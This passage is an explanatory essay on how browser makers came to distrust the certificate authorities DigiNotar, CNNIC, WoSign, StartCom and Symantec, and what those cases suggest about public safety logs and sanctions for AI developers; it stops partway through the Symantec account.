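# The distrust of Symantec, WoSign and StartCom as precedents for sanctioning AI developers

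## How do browsers decide which certificate authorities to trust?

Between 2015 and 2018 the makers of the main web browsers penalised, and eventually stopped trusting, three certificate authorities (CAs), Symantec, WoSign and StartCom. CAs are organisations that check who controls a website and issue its certificate, a signed file that browsers use to confirm which cryptographic key belongs to the site. The browser makers acted without an order from any court or regulator, relying on public records, outside reports and their own enquiries. They penalised even Symantec, which had issued about a third of the web's certificates. The cases matter to AI governance because some proposals would have AI developers keep public records of their safety work, and such records are of little use unless somebody can act on the failures they reveal.

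### One visit to a website

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser requests the site's certificate, which contains the site's name and a public key. The bank keeps the matching private key secret, and only a server with that private key can complete the connection. But anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim that it belongs to the bank, so a certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate to vouch that the name and the public key belong together. The browser checks that the certificate is in date, that it names the right site and that the signature leads back to a CA on a list that came with the browser. If any check fails, the visitor sees a warning page.

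Most website certificates trace back to a CA's root certificate in two steps. The CA keeps the root's key offline and under guard, and uses it to sign intermediate certificates, whose keys then sign the certificates that websites use. Unless the CA sets a technical limit on an intermediate certificate, anyone who holds its key can produce a working certificate for any website.

The bank chose one CA, but the browser would accept a certificate in the bank's name from any CA on its list. Cloudflare (2025), a company that runs part of the web's infrastructure, likens the list to "a castle with 150 doors". Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) call this "weakest-link" security in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. A site owner who picks a careful CA is still exposed to failures at any of the others.

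Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava point out in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* that organisations bear the cost of certificates while users at large benefit. Some sites pay nothing, since the free CA Let's Encrypt now issues most certificates of the simplest kind, but where anyone pays a CA, it is the site. Visitors have no contract with the CA and have probably never heard of it, but their passwords are at risk if it vouches for an impostor. A site owner who wants a certificate quickly and cheaply loses nothing when the CA is careless with other people's domains, so customers alone exert little discipline on CAs.

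Browser makers decide which certificate authorities (CAs) their browsers trust. Grindal and colleagues argue that they have a commercial interest in public confidence in the web. If a browser maker removes a CA from its trusted list, the browser shows a warning instead of the website when a site uses that CA's certificates, so site owners don't want to buy them. The browser maker needs nobody's permission to do this because it changes only its own software.

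### Root programs, rules and auditors

A browser or operating system maker decides which CAs its software trusts through its root program, which consists of a team and a set of rules. Apple, Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, run the best-known programs. Mozilla appoints named people to make the decisions, consults the public before it changes its policy, and lets a CA appeal to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders. Google launched a separate program for its Chrome browser only in 2022. *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) leaves decisions to Google's "sole discretion". The possible penalties are removal, limits on which of a CA's certificates Chrome accepts, and other technical or policy restrictions. As a general test, a CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it. The policy measures value chiefly by how much real websites use the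 CA, so a heavily used CA starts with an advantage.

CAs and browser makers agree on minimum rules for issuing certificates, called the Baseline Requirements, through the CA/Browser Forum, which adopted the first version in November 2011. The central duty is to verify, by one of several listed methods, that the applicant controls the website's name. Issuing a certificate in breach of the rules is called misissuance. No single organisation can grant an exemption, and Google says this includes itself. Each CA must also publish a practice statement describing how it works, and it can get into trouble for failing to follow that statement as well as for breaking the common rules.

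Outside auditors examine every CA at least once a year. The CA hires the auditors, and Bowen (2016) noted in *Audit requirements*, a post to Mozilla's policy mailing list, that it also defines the scope of the audit. Under WebTrust, one of the two main audit schemes, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the facts about the CA, often as its own management has asserted them, are fairly stated. In *What's Wrong with the Ecosystem*, a talk to the Forum around 2018, Google's Ryan Sleevi told auditors that "rampant detectable misissuance" had caused a crisis of faith, and reminded them that their reports were meant for browsers and web users.

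The complaint persists in Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026), which describes standard audit reports as giving only limited visibility into a CA's controls and how the auditor tested them. For audit periods that start in July 2027 or later, Mozilla will require a much more detailed report. The CA need not publish it but must provide it within 30 days if Mozilla asks. Mozilla can already order a new audit at the CA's expense and require a different auditor. In an ordinary year, however, the CA will still hire its own auditor.

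### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency (CT) gives outsiders something to inspect for themselves. A team at Google developed it in 2013, after attacks of the kind that brought down the Dutch CA DigiNotar. It is a system of public, append-only logs, and it works in three steps:

1. Someone, normally the CA, submits a certificate to a log, usually in a preliminary version just before issuing it.
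2. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a signed and dated promise to record the certificate. Chrome allows the log 24 hours to keep that promise.
3. Anyone may search the log.

Browsers that enforce Certificate Transparency reject certificates without the required signed certificate timestamps, so certificate authorities have a strong reason to log every certificate they issue. Independent monitors reread the logs to check that no operator has deleted or altered an entry. By April 2025 the logs had recorded more than 17 billion certificates, according to Cloudflare, though only six organisations were running them.

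A log entry proves that a certificate existed by a certain time, but not that the CA made its checks. A fraudulent certificate for the bank looks much like a legitimate one, and Syta and colleagues note that the CA may be the only party with the information to tell whether a name and a key belong together. The bank does know which certificates it ordered, which is why it matters so much that anyone can search the logs. But the search can only find a certificate after it has been issued, and an attacker may have used it for days before anybody looks.

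A proposed AI safety log would apply this arrangement to AI developers. It would be a public, append-only record of a developer's safety decisions, tests and incidents, which outsiders could compare with the developer's safety framework, meaning its published commitments on testing for and guarding against severe risks. An entry could prove that the developer had reported a given test result by a given day and had not rewritten it since, but not that the test was any good or that the developer had entered everything. CT relies on browsers for completeness, since they reject unlogged certificates, and an AI safety log would need some equivalent. Developers publish frameworks and reports on particular models, but a web page that its owner can edit is not an append-only log, and it is unclear whether any developer keeps a full AI safety log as of late 2026.

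### DigiNotar, 2011

Browser makers were punishing CAs before CT existed. An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and obtained the first false certificate on 10 July, according to *Black Tulip*, the investigation report for the Dutch government (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but did not tell Mozilla, although some of them were for Mozilla's add-ons site. It missed one that was valid for Google's services, which an attacker used for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and its users. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Google was not a DigiNotar customer. The false certificate was discovered because Chrome had a built-in record of which keys to expect for Google's sites.

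Google told Mozilla about the fraudulent certificate on 29 August. Mozilla's first notice, *Fraudulent *.google.com Certificate* (Nightingale, 2011), records that an updated Firefox without DigiNotar's root was out by late the next evening. The removal was incomplete at first because Mozilla, at the Dutch government's request, exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued under the state's own root. Days later the government audited the company and withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption. Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) announced on 3 September that Chrome would reject every CA that DigiNotar operated. Deleting the root was also insufficient, since Firefox could still accept a DigiNotar certificate if another CA had vouched for it. Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) describes the fix, a Firefox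 release that marked the root and several intermediates as explicitly distrusted.

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for the removal: DigiNotar had kept quiet about the breach, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were using them against real people. Later findings supported the second reason. Mozilla knew of more than 200 false certificates at the time, and investigators later identified 531. They warned that even this list was incomplete, because DigiNotar had stored its logs on servers the intruder controlled and there was evidence of tampering.

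Comodo, a much bigger CA, had also issued false certificates that year and kept its place. Mozilla said this was because Comodo had caught the problem, contained it and reported it at once. Some commenters on the notice suspected that Comodo's size had helped. One suggested blocking only the certificates that a CA had issued between certain dates, so that browsers could also punish "too-big-to-fail" CAs. Two cases are too few to show whether conduct or size made the difference, though Mozilla's stated reasons all concern conduct. Another commenter accused Mozilla of acting as judge, jury and executioner. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that anyone who disagreed with the decision could use another browser. DigiNotar soon filed for bankruptcy, as eWeek's *Dutch CA Files for Bankruptcy After Security Breach* reported.

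### CNNIC, 2015

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a non-profit under the Chinese government's internet regulator, lost its standing as a trusted authority because of one certificate issued for a test. It gave MCS, an Egyptian company, an intermediate certificate that had no technical limits and was valid for 23 days. MCS put the key in a firewall that could intercept encrypted traffic, and when someone on its network browsed the web, the firewall began producing certificates for Google's domains. Google learned of this on 20 March, according to its notice, *Maintaining digital certificate security* (Langley, 2015). Both Google and Mozilla blocked the intermediate certificate before deciding what to do about CNNIC itself.

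Neither Google nor CNNIC believed that the false certificates had been used outside MCS's test network. In its *Clarification on some media's claim*, CNNIC denied having issued any certificate for interception. Mozilla accepted that interception had not been CNNIC's purpose and based its case on CNNIC's own documents. Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015) compares CNNIC's issuing of the intermediate certificate with its practice statement, which made no provision for such a certificate, and with its letters to Mozilla. In 2012 CNNIC had written that it never issued intermediates to third parties. In 2013 it had confirmed that it understood that knowingly misissuing certificates could lead to its removal from Firefox. Mozilla also doubted that an audit would have caught the breach. The certificate's short life fell outside any audit period, the rules required checking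 only a small sample (one certificate or 3% of those issued), and many auditors might have let an expired certificate pass without a formal finding.

Mozilla had punished earlier breaches more lightly. In 2012 it found that Trustwave, an American CA, had knowingly issued two intermediate certificates so that a company could intercept traffic on its own network, and it only blocked those two certificates. In 2013 it delayed a pending application from the Turkish CA TurkTrust by about five months for an extra audit, and it restricted the French government's CA to French domains. Trustwave's conduct looks worse than CNNIC's if judged by intent, but Mozilla argued that CNNIC's breach was more severe, mainly because CNNIC had violated its own practice statement. The stronger defence is probably that Mozilla had warned every CA after the Trustwave affair and CNNIC had replied in writing.

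The two browser makers then chose different penalties. On 1 April 2015 Google announced that it would drop CNNIC's roots from its products. Its products would continue to accept existing certificates for a limited time, using a public list, and CNNIC would have to log all its certificates in CT before it could apply to return. Mozilla left the roots in place and used a date cut-off, which rejects only the certificates on one side of a stated date. Firefox would refuse any CNNIC certificate dated 1 April 2015 or later, but websites could keep using older ones.

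Mozilla's version relies on a date that the CA writes, so a CA could evade the penalty by backdating certificates. Mozilla acknowledged this and said it would ask CNNIC for a complete list of its valid certificates and publish it, so that any certificate with an early date that was missing from the list could be recognized as backdated. WoSign later showed why such a precaution was necessary when it backdated certificates. Chrome now generally applies its date cut-offs to the date in the SCT, which comes from the log, so a CA cannot evade them simply by backdating the certificate.

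## How were WoSign and StartCom caught and punished?

WoSign, a Chinese CA, and StartCom, an Israeli one, had both gained many customers by giving certificates away (Ristic, 2017). On 17 August 2016 the security team at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. Google's notice, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016), treats this message as the start of the investigation. CT played no part at this stage, though it later supplied the best evidence.

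A week later Gervase Markham, who led Mozilla's inquiry, posted a first list of incidents to Mozilla's policy mailing list under the title *Incidents involving the CA WoSign* (Markham, 2016). Richard Wang, WoSign's chief executive, replied there publicly, and anyone on the mailing list could question him.

### A certificate for GitHub

The GitHub certificate was already 14 months old. In June 2015, Stephen Schrauger was requesting a certificate for med.ucf.edu, part of a university's website, when he mistakenly included www.ucf.edu as well, and WoSign approved it. To test whether the fault affected other sites, he tried GitHub, which gives its users web addresses under its own domains. He proved that he controlled his own address and received a certificate that also covered github.com.

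WoSign's system checked that the applicant controlled a domain, but then let the applicant add other domains before submitting the order. The certificate covered all of them, including those WoSign had never checked. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a public list of the incidents, gives the example of a customer who proved control of netwi.ru and then added mx.idisk.su. An attacker who owned any domain could have used the same flaw to impersonate someone else's site. WoSign (2016) counted 12 certificates affected by this flaw, and 21 more from a related bug that gave the holder of a subdomain a certificate for the parent domain.

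WoSign noticed and revoked the GitHub certificate the next day, because "github" was on its list of high-value names, but it didn't search for other misissued certificates. It closed the hole two months later in an unrelated upgrade. The certificate for the university was still valid when Markham drafted his first message. Mozilla's policy required WoSign to report the misissuance, but it had not.

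WoSign's annual audit did not mention the problem either. Wang told the mailing list that it was too technical for most auditors to find. The audit report did cover 1,132 certificates that used an outdated algorithm and expired too late, and 392 with duplicate serial numbers, but WoSign had told the auditor about both. Google's Ryan Sleevi asked how WoSign's managers could have assured the auditor that the company followed the rules when they knew about the misissued certificates. Wang replied that he had not thought the matter serious enough to include.

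WoSign only began logging all its new certificates in CT in July 2016. During the inquiry it added more than 101,000 from 2015 and said that these were all of them. Peter Bowen, a participant on the list, soon found a missing one using Censys, a search engine that collects certificates from live websites. WoSign traced the gap to a fault in which two of its servers had signed the same order. In 16 cases, the customer had installed one version while WoSign had kept and logged the other, so its records did not match what was in use on the web.

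Mozilla cleared WoSign of blame for one of the certificates it was accused over. A participant had presented a certificate that WoSign had issued for alicdn.com, a domain of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, although Alibaba had not ordered it. Mozilla concluded that an attacker had briefly controlled content on the domain and so passed WoSign's checks.

### How the backdating came to light

WoSign was accused of putting false dates on certificates to get around a ban. This charge was more damaging than the complaints about its carelessly written software, which alone might have led to a milder penalty.

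When a CA signs a certificate, it uses a hash function to reduce the contents to a short, fixed-length summary, then signs the summary. SHA-1 had been the usual hash function for years, but it had become too weak to rely on because an attacker might find a way to produce two different certificates with the same summary. The Baseline Requirements therefore banned CAs from issuing SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016, but some customers with old equipment still needed them.

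Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date of 1 January 2016 or later. But the CA writes that date itself, so it could sign a SHA-1 certificate in March 2016, date it December 2015, and browsers would accept it.

SCTs, which the logs date, can expose this. When a certificate contains an SCT, the CA must have obtained it before signing the finished certificate. So if the SCT is from January, the CA can't have completed the certificate in December. Mozilla's list gives three cases in which the SCT came after the ban (all times are GMT):

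| Website | Start date written by WoSign | Date of the SCT | Gap in full days |
|---|---|---|---|
| yffsc.com | 19 December 2015, 20:37 | 4 January 2016, 10:11 | 15 |
| congfubao.com | 20 December 2015, 08:29 | 5 January 2016, 05:52 | 15 |
| my.xbniao.com | 20 December 2015, 07:48 | 18 January 2016, 05:33 | 28 |

Three more certificates, for passport.huayingjuhe.com, puxbao.com and modai.cc, had a start date of 20 December and SCTs from 31 December. The SCTs prove that WoSign backdated the certificates by at least ten days, but not that it broke the ban, because SHA-1 was still allowed on 31 December.

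Such gaps were far longer than usual for WoSign. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, which Markham and his colleagues published on 26 September, counts 898 WoSign certificates of the same type with embedded SCTs. Most had a gap of under three hours, and apart from these six, none exceeded 51 hours. All were "extended validation" certificates, for which the CA makes extra checks on the company behind the site. Chrome displayed such certificates differently from ordinary ones only if they had SCTs. Ordinary certificates did not need SCTs in 2016, so this proof was unavailable for most of the suspect certificates.

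### The other suspect certificates

Mozilla suspected 62 certificates in all, including those six. It found 939 SHA-1 certificates that WoSign had made from a template with a fixed expiry date of 29 December 2016. Almost all had start dates on Chinese working days, and nearly all the start times fell within office hours, with a dip at lunch, so employees had evidently approved them by hand. The 62 suspected certificates were the main exception. They were dated Sunday 20 December 2015, and their start times were spread over the full 24 hours in China. Mozilla thought it very unlikely that staff had come in that Sunday to approve a record number of certificates around the clock. A program that inserted a false date would explain the pattern better. It may have made up the time of day as well, since the start time for yffsc.com is more than ten hours away from the time on its SCT.

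Many of the suspect certificates had a newer counterpart for the same website, signed with SHA-1's replacement, SHA-256. For congfubao.com, the SCTs of the two certificates were 17 seconds apart, so WoSign had almost certainly made them together. Mozilla suggested, on weaker evidence, that the same was true of other pairs, including one that would extend the backdating to June 2016. In the discussion that followed, *WoSign and StartCom* (Markham, 2016), Andrew Ayer pointed out that the June pair had different keys and serial numbers. Markham corrected the document and said that the link was a conjecture and the case didn't depend on it. WoSign said that customers had bought a SHA-1 certificate in December and come back months later for a newer one, which is possible for pairs without SCTs.

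In June 2016, meanwhile, the security company Computest had produced better evidence while testing StartEncrypt, StartCom's new tool for issuing certificates automatically. By changing one number in the request, it obtained a SHA-1 certificate from WoSign with a start date of 20 December 2015. Five days later it obtained another. Mozilla's bug report, *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date* (Wilson), reproduces the public warning that Computest issued on 1 July, nearly seven weeks before GitHub's complaint. Wang explained that 20 December was the day WoSign had stopped using the code. Even if so, WoSign still had a working system that could issue a banned certificate and backdate it to that Sunday.

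The experiment is strong evidence against the certificates as a group, but it can't establish the date of each one, and it doesn't show whether WoSign's managers knew.

Sources give different totals because they count different things:

- **62** is the number with a start date on that Sunday. It includes the two that Computest obtained, so Mozilla held WoSign responsible for issuing 60 deliberately.
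- **64** is the number on an anonymous list that WoSign checked one by one. It blamed a bug for six, attributed two to Computest's test, and defended the other 56 as normal. Nine of those, it said, were simply December orders.
- **67** is a rough estimate in Mozilla's list of incidents, which gives no derivation for it.

WoSign admitted to backdating only the eight certificates for which someone else had proof of the date: the six with signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) and the two from the test.

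### The link to StartCom

By early September, people were also asking whether WoSign controlled StartCom. A website had published Israeli company records showing that StartCom had changed hands. Wang told the list that the website's author was a former StartCom employee who had broken a confidentiality agreement, and warned that anyone who copied the material would increase the man's penalty. Others replied that the records were public, and reposted them. Wang insisted that WoSign and StartCom were "two independent company".

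Mozilla asked a Hebrew-speaking lawyer to examine the documents, which showed that WoSign had owned all of StartCom since 1 November 2015, through companies in Britain and Hong Kong. One CA may buy another, but Mozilla's policy requires them to disclose the purchase. WoSign promised in its report of 16 September that there would be an announcement once the transaction was complete, and a press release three days later described "an equity investment". Wang was by then both WoSign's chief executive and StartCom's sole director.

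Mozilla looked for signs that StartCom shared WoSign's systems, because ownership alone did not prove that StartCom issued certificates badly. Every certificate has a serial number, and the first digit of WoSign's, written in base 16 (digits 0 to F), was always between 1 and 6. WoSign gave Mozilla the code that it said produced the numbers, but that code would make every first digit from 1 to F equally likely. Ten serial numbers in a row would then all begin with 1 to 6 only about once in 10,000 times. Mozilla never explained the discrepancy, but it could still use the pattern as a sign that a certificate came from WoSign's systems.

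StartCom closed its website for an upgrade on 18 December 2015 and reopened it on 22 December. From then on its serial numbers had the same peculiarity as WoSign's, and its new intermediate certificates followed WoSign's naming style. Its quiet days moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday. During the closure StartCom issued three certificates for Wang's personal blog, in WoSign's name. Mozilla concluded that StartCom was using WoSign's systems or a copy of them.

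### The Tyro certificates

The most telling evidence involved Tyro, an Australian payments company. Payment firms had particular trouble giving up SHA-1 because shops were slow to replace old terminals. They could legitimately ask for an exception, as another payments company, Worldpay, did in February 2016 when it requested eight SHA-1 certificates. After a public discussion, the browser makers reluctantly agreed that Symantec could issue them. Wang had attended the CA/Browser Forum meeting that debated the request, so WoSign knew how seriously browser makers took the ban.

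Tyro's SHA-1 certificate, from a Symantec company, expired on 7 June 2016, two weeks after Tyro bought a SHA-256 replacement. On 8 June, another SHA-1 certificate for Tyro's domain appeared in a CT log. It came from StartCom, with which Tyro had not done business before, and its start date was 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed. Its serial number was in WoSign's style and its expiry date matched WoSign's template, but it was issued from one of StartCom's old intermediates. Mozilla knew of only one other StartCom certificate with this combination, also for Tyro.

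Mozilla considered two explanations. Tyro might have ordered certificates from an unfamiliar CA six months early, during that CA's shutdown, and left them unused until its old one expired. Or Tyro might have found in May that it still needed SHA-1, and StartCom might have helped by backdating the certificates. Mozilla thought the second explanation more plausible, and a participant, Nick Lamb, soon found support for it. On 2 June, a trade blog had reproduced an apparent notice from Tyro warning customers that the new certificate would not work on older versions of Windows XP. Tyro is unlikely to have sent this warning if it already had a SHA-1 certificate.

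The Tyro case mattered because it suggested that StartCom had misdated certificates deliberately. A bug could explain a wrong date, but StartCom had apparently issued two unusual certificates to meet one customer's urgent need. The case also linked the two CAs by conduct as well as ownership, and Mozilla decided to treat them alike.

### WoSign's defence

WoSign blamed software for the eight certificates it admitted to. According to its report, customers had placed the six extended validation orders before the deadline, and WoSign's system had "pre-signed" the certificates with SHA-1, but problems with payment or paperwork delayed the orders. When they resumed in January, the system correctly made SHA-256 versions, but a bug sent the old versions to the logs as well. WoSign also quoted an email Wang sent to staff on 30 December 2015, ordering them to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates, with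 "NO EXCEPTION".

This account can't be dismissed entirely, since an SCT proves when a certificate was made but not why, but it covers only six certificates. To explain the rest, WoSign said it issued certificates every weekend and that its total for 20 December was unremarkable. Mozilla's comparison had already addressed this by separating certificates that staff approved by hand from automated ones, which were the only kind that normally appeared on Sundays. Kathleen Wilson, who ran Mozilla's root program, concluded that WoSign had intentionally bent the rules and had kept up the deception after Mozilla asked about it.

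WoSign offered a settlement before Mozilla published the backdating evidence. In a message to the mailing list, Wang (2016) apologised for the misissued certificates and proposed that Mozilla continue to accept WoSign's older certificates, provided that those issued from 2015 onwards were in CT. Starting in September, WoSign would issue certificates only to customers in China and include an SCT in each one. WoSign would also pay for Mozilla to send an auditor to its offices. Wang pointed out that WoSign served about 120,000 websites in China, including those of government ministries, online banks and six of the ten largest online shops.

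Mozilla refused, arguing that its users in China needed a trustworthy CA as much as users elsewhere did. This half of the proposal would have confined the harm to the people most likely to encounter WoSign's certificates. The other half, which would have used Certificate Transparency (CT) to decide which certificates to accept, was more sensible, and Google later did something similar in its penalty.

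### The penalties

During the inquiry, Lamb complained in *Sanctions short of distrust* (Lamb, 2016) that Mozilla often left a failing CA alone because removing it would hurt too many websites and users. Mozilla did have a milder option than removal. It had used a date cut-off against CNNIC the year before, and it was now preparing a similar one.

Apple, Mozilla and Google each made their own decision. Apple acted first, on 30 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Follows Mozilla And Apple In Blocking New WoSign And StartCom Certificates*, and its statement (Apple, 2016) appeared on Mozilla's list the next day. Mozilla published its plan on 13 October in *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (Wilson, 2016), and Google's followed on 31 October.

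| | Mozilla | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Seven roots of WoSign and StartCom | One WoSign intermediate | Both CAs |
| **Cut-off** | Start date after 21 October 2016 | Not in CT by 19 September 2016 | Issued after 21 October 2016 |
| **Older certificates** | Accepted until they expire or their owners replace them | Accepted until they expire, unless revoked or Apple decides otherwise | Accepted for a time, if they meet Chrome's CT policy or belong to certain known customers |
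| **Known backdated certificates** | Blocked one by one | No separate measure | No separate measure |
| **Auditor** | Permanent ban on Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office | No measure | No measure |
| **Return** | With new roots, from 1 June 2017 | No terms announced | No terms announced |
| **Evasion** | Immediate and permanent loss of trust | No specific threat | Immediate and complete loss of trust |

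The size of the two CAs shaped these choices. WoSign said it had issued 230,000 certificates. Sleevi, who also advised Mozilla's root program, calculated that a full list of the valid ones would add more than six megabytes to a browser, when even a tenth of a megabyte was too much for mobile users. Google instead used a limited list of customers' domains and relied on CT for the rest, but warned that some legitimate certificates would still stop working in Chrome 56.

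Mozilla's cut-off caused less disruption, but like the one against CNNIC, it could be evaded by backdating certificates, and this time Mozilla had just accused the CA of doing that. Ayer had objected to such a penalty for this reason early in September. Mozilla therefore threatened to remove both CAs immediately if anybody found another backdated certificate. The threat was fairly credible because a backdated certificate is only useful on a working website, where others can find it. Tyro's backdated certificate had appeared in a log a day after its old certificate expired.

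Mozilla also had to consider customers who had done nothing wrong. Wilson's draft mentioned both 1 October and 21 October as the cut-off, and one website owner wrote that he had a StartCom certificate from 4 October. Markham argued for the later date so that nobody would find their new certificate was about to fail.

Apple's penalty was the narrowest. Its products did not include WoSign's roots, but accepted WoSign's certificates because StartCom and Comodo had vouched for them. Apple blocked the intermediate certificate that WoSign used for free certificates and took no action against StartCom for the time being. In November a participant noticed that Apple had not blocked a second WoSign intermediate with the same name in Chinese. Another, Thijs Alkemade, found that the block was not yet working on his up-to-date Mac. Apple's *Lists of available trusted root certificates in watchOS* confirms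 that the block later took effect.

### The auditor and the terms for return

Mozilla banned Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office for missing problems that a competent auditor should have seen. In 2015 Google had found that WoSign's certificates broke the company's own practice statement in several ways, some of which affected most of the certificates it issued. WoSign's first report to the inquiry then included a screenshot that appeared to show software from December 2011 on a server that checked domains, although the rules required CAs to install recommended security updates within six months. Markham said the ban was permanent and applied to the office's audits of any CA in the world, but not to other branches of the firm.

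To return, WoSign would have to apply with new roots, so that readmission would not extend trust to any undiscovered false certificates issued under the old ones. It also had to list and carry out reforms, have its practice statement forbid backdating certificates by more than a day, pass new audits that included a security review of its systems, and include signed timestamps from two independent Certificate Transparency logs in every certificate. StartCom could apply before June 2017 if it convinced the mailing list's participants that WoSign did not control StartCom's staff or code.

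Mozilla had first proposed a minimum exclusion of one year. Stefan Paletta, a participant, asked why the CA should have to wait, since an audit good enough for readmission in a year ought to be good enough now. He suggested one possible reason, that a fixed exclusion would deter other CAs. Erwann Abalea replied that auditors can only examine the past, so a new audit would find the same failures again. On that view, the CA needed time to build a better record.

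### Removal and closure

WoSign's owners agreed to replace Wang, but he was still acting chief executive in mid-November 2016. Xiaosheng Tan, who was looking for a successor, told the list that candidates were hesitant to accept the job in the circumstances. Apple extended its penalty to both CAs, refusing certificates with a start date of 1 December 2016 or later. Microsoft had announced nothing by April 2017, as Ristic noted. That August it said that Windows 10 would stop accepting new certificates from either CA after September.

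The browser makers then withdrew the remaining exceptions. Google removed them in Chrome 61, released in September 2017. Mozilla deleted the old roots from Firefox 58 in January 2018, about two years earlier than Markham had estimated when he assumed Mozilla would wait for the last certificates to expire.

StartCom created new roots and tried to regain browsers' trust, helped for a time by a cross-signature from the French CA Certinomis, but it failed. In November 2017 it announced that it would close, and it stopped issuing certificates on 1 January 2018. WoSign changed its name to WoTrus and survived as a reseller of other CAs' certificates.

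## How did Symantec lose the browsers' trust?

Symantec, an American security company, sold certificates under several brands, including VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. According to Google, it had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates as of January 2015. It lost the browser makers' trust in two stages. In 2015 it emerged that its own staff had issued test certificates for other people's domains, and Google's main penalty was to make Symantec record all its new certificates in CT. In January 2017 an outside researcher searched the CT logs and found more test certificates, this time from one of Symantec's partners, and the penalty that followed ended Symantec's business as a CA.

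### The test certificates of 2015

In September 2015 Google discovered through a Certificate Transparency (CT) log that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. Symantec investigated and reported 23 such test certificates, covering five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then searched the logs for a few minutes, found several more, and passed them to the other root programs on 6 October. Six days later Symantec disclosed another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

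The certificates for real domains were more dangerous than those for unregistered ones, because anyone with the private keys could have impersonated the sites. Unregistered domains had no websites to impersonate, and until April 2014 the Baseline Requirements had generally allowed certificates for them. Symantec said that none of the certificates had left its network. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public list of the company's failures and its replies, questions this because some of the certificates, including one for www.google.com, had appeared in CT logs.

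Symantec gave three causes: it had missed the 2014 rule change, its software testers could order certificates through old tools without review, and the staff who did review orders skipped steps when the request came from a colleague. The practice went back to 2009. Symantec dismissed three employees.

Google was also concerned that Symantec had failed to find the full extent of the problem even after a warning and an internal audit. It therefore announced that from 1 June 2016 it would expect every certificate issued by Symantec itself to comply with Chrome's CT policy. Until then, this had applied only to extended validation certificates. Symantec also had to explain why it had missed the certificates that Google found, and pay for new audits, including an outside security review of the testing tool.

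Mozilla made similar demands and tracked them publicly. Wilson, in *Symantec Action Items regarding misissued test certs*, reports that the accounting firm Deloitte analysed about 2.18 million active Symantec certificates, checking the riskiest by hand and a sample of the rest. Meanwhile, Symantec issued a few more test certificates because its new check on domain names ran only after the system had signed the certificate. Symantec fixed this, and Wilson marked every item as complete. A commenter had asked how many times a CA was allowed to fail and why Mozilla was treating Symantec differently from CNNIC, and Wilson referred them to Mozilla's policies and earlier discussions.

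### A search of the logs

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who had taken part in the WoSign inquiry and founded the certificate management company SSLMate, posted a list of suspect certificates to Mozilla's mailing list. He had found them in the CT logs. Symantec's *Issue T*, a later reply to Mozilla, puts the number at roughly 270, from several CAs, with "test" or "example" in the details that identify the holder. SecurityWeek's *Symantec Revokes Wrongly Issued Certificates* reported that some were for example.com, a reserved domain, and that Ayer had confirmed its owner had not authorised them.

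In SearchSecurity's *Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs*, Ayer counted 108 bad Symantec certificates. Nine contained at least one domain that nobody had checked, and 99 contained an unchecked company name. He needed no inside information to find them, but he could only find certificates that looked wrong, so he would have missed any that a partner had issued without checks to an applicant with a plausible name.

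Symantec counted 127 improperly issued certificates, including 21 from 2010 to 2012. Symantec (2017) traced all of them to CrossCert, a South Korean company that was one of four partners able to check applicants and approve certificates in Symantec's name. Nothing in a certificate showed that a partner had approved it. In October 2016, CrossCert started offering trial certificates so that customers could check whether their equipment accepted Symantec's roots before paying for a real certificate. These trial certificates made up 93 of the 127. CrossCert had made another 12 for its own tests. One certificate named dev119money.com, an unregistered domain, because somebody had left out the dot after "dev".

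Symantec's software had flagged most of the recent mis-issued certificates. It held any order containing the word "test" until a person cleared the warning, and CrossCert's managers had cleared them. Symantec later explained that it needed a way to override the warnings because they also caught innocent names such as www.flatestimate.com. But it admitted that it never reviewed the records of these overrides. It had not retrained its partners after the 2015 affair either, on the grounds that the affair concerned a tool they couldn't use. This was a narrow reading, since two of the three causes Symantec had identified had nothing to do with the tool.

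Symantec cut off CrossCert's access on the day of Ayer's message and revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid the next morning.

### From 127 certificates to 30,000

Participants on the mailing list then asked how Symantec had supervised CrossCert. Symantec (2017) answered on 12 February that it had relied on outside audits to find out whether partners were checking applicants properly. CrossCert's audit gave very little assurance of this. Ernst & Young's Korean office had looked at 25 certificates, and said that CrossCert had left some of its issuing authorities out of the sample to save money. The latest audit covered July 2015 to June 2016, but none of the 127 certificates was issued in that period. They all dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016.

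Symantec also found that CrossCert had kept incomplete records of the telephone calls its staff made to confirm who was applying. Without complete records, nobody could show that CrossCert had checked its other certificates properly, so the problem grew from 127 certificates to all those CrossCert had issued. Symantec closed the partner program. It promised to repeat the checks on about 11,600 active certificates from CrossCert and to review the paperwork for about 20,000 from the other three partners, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur.

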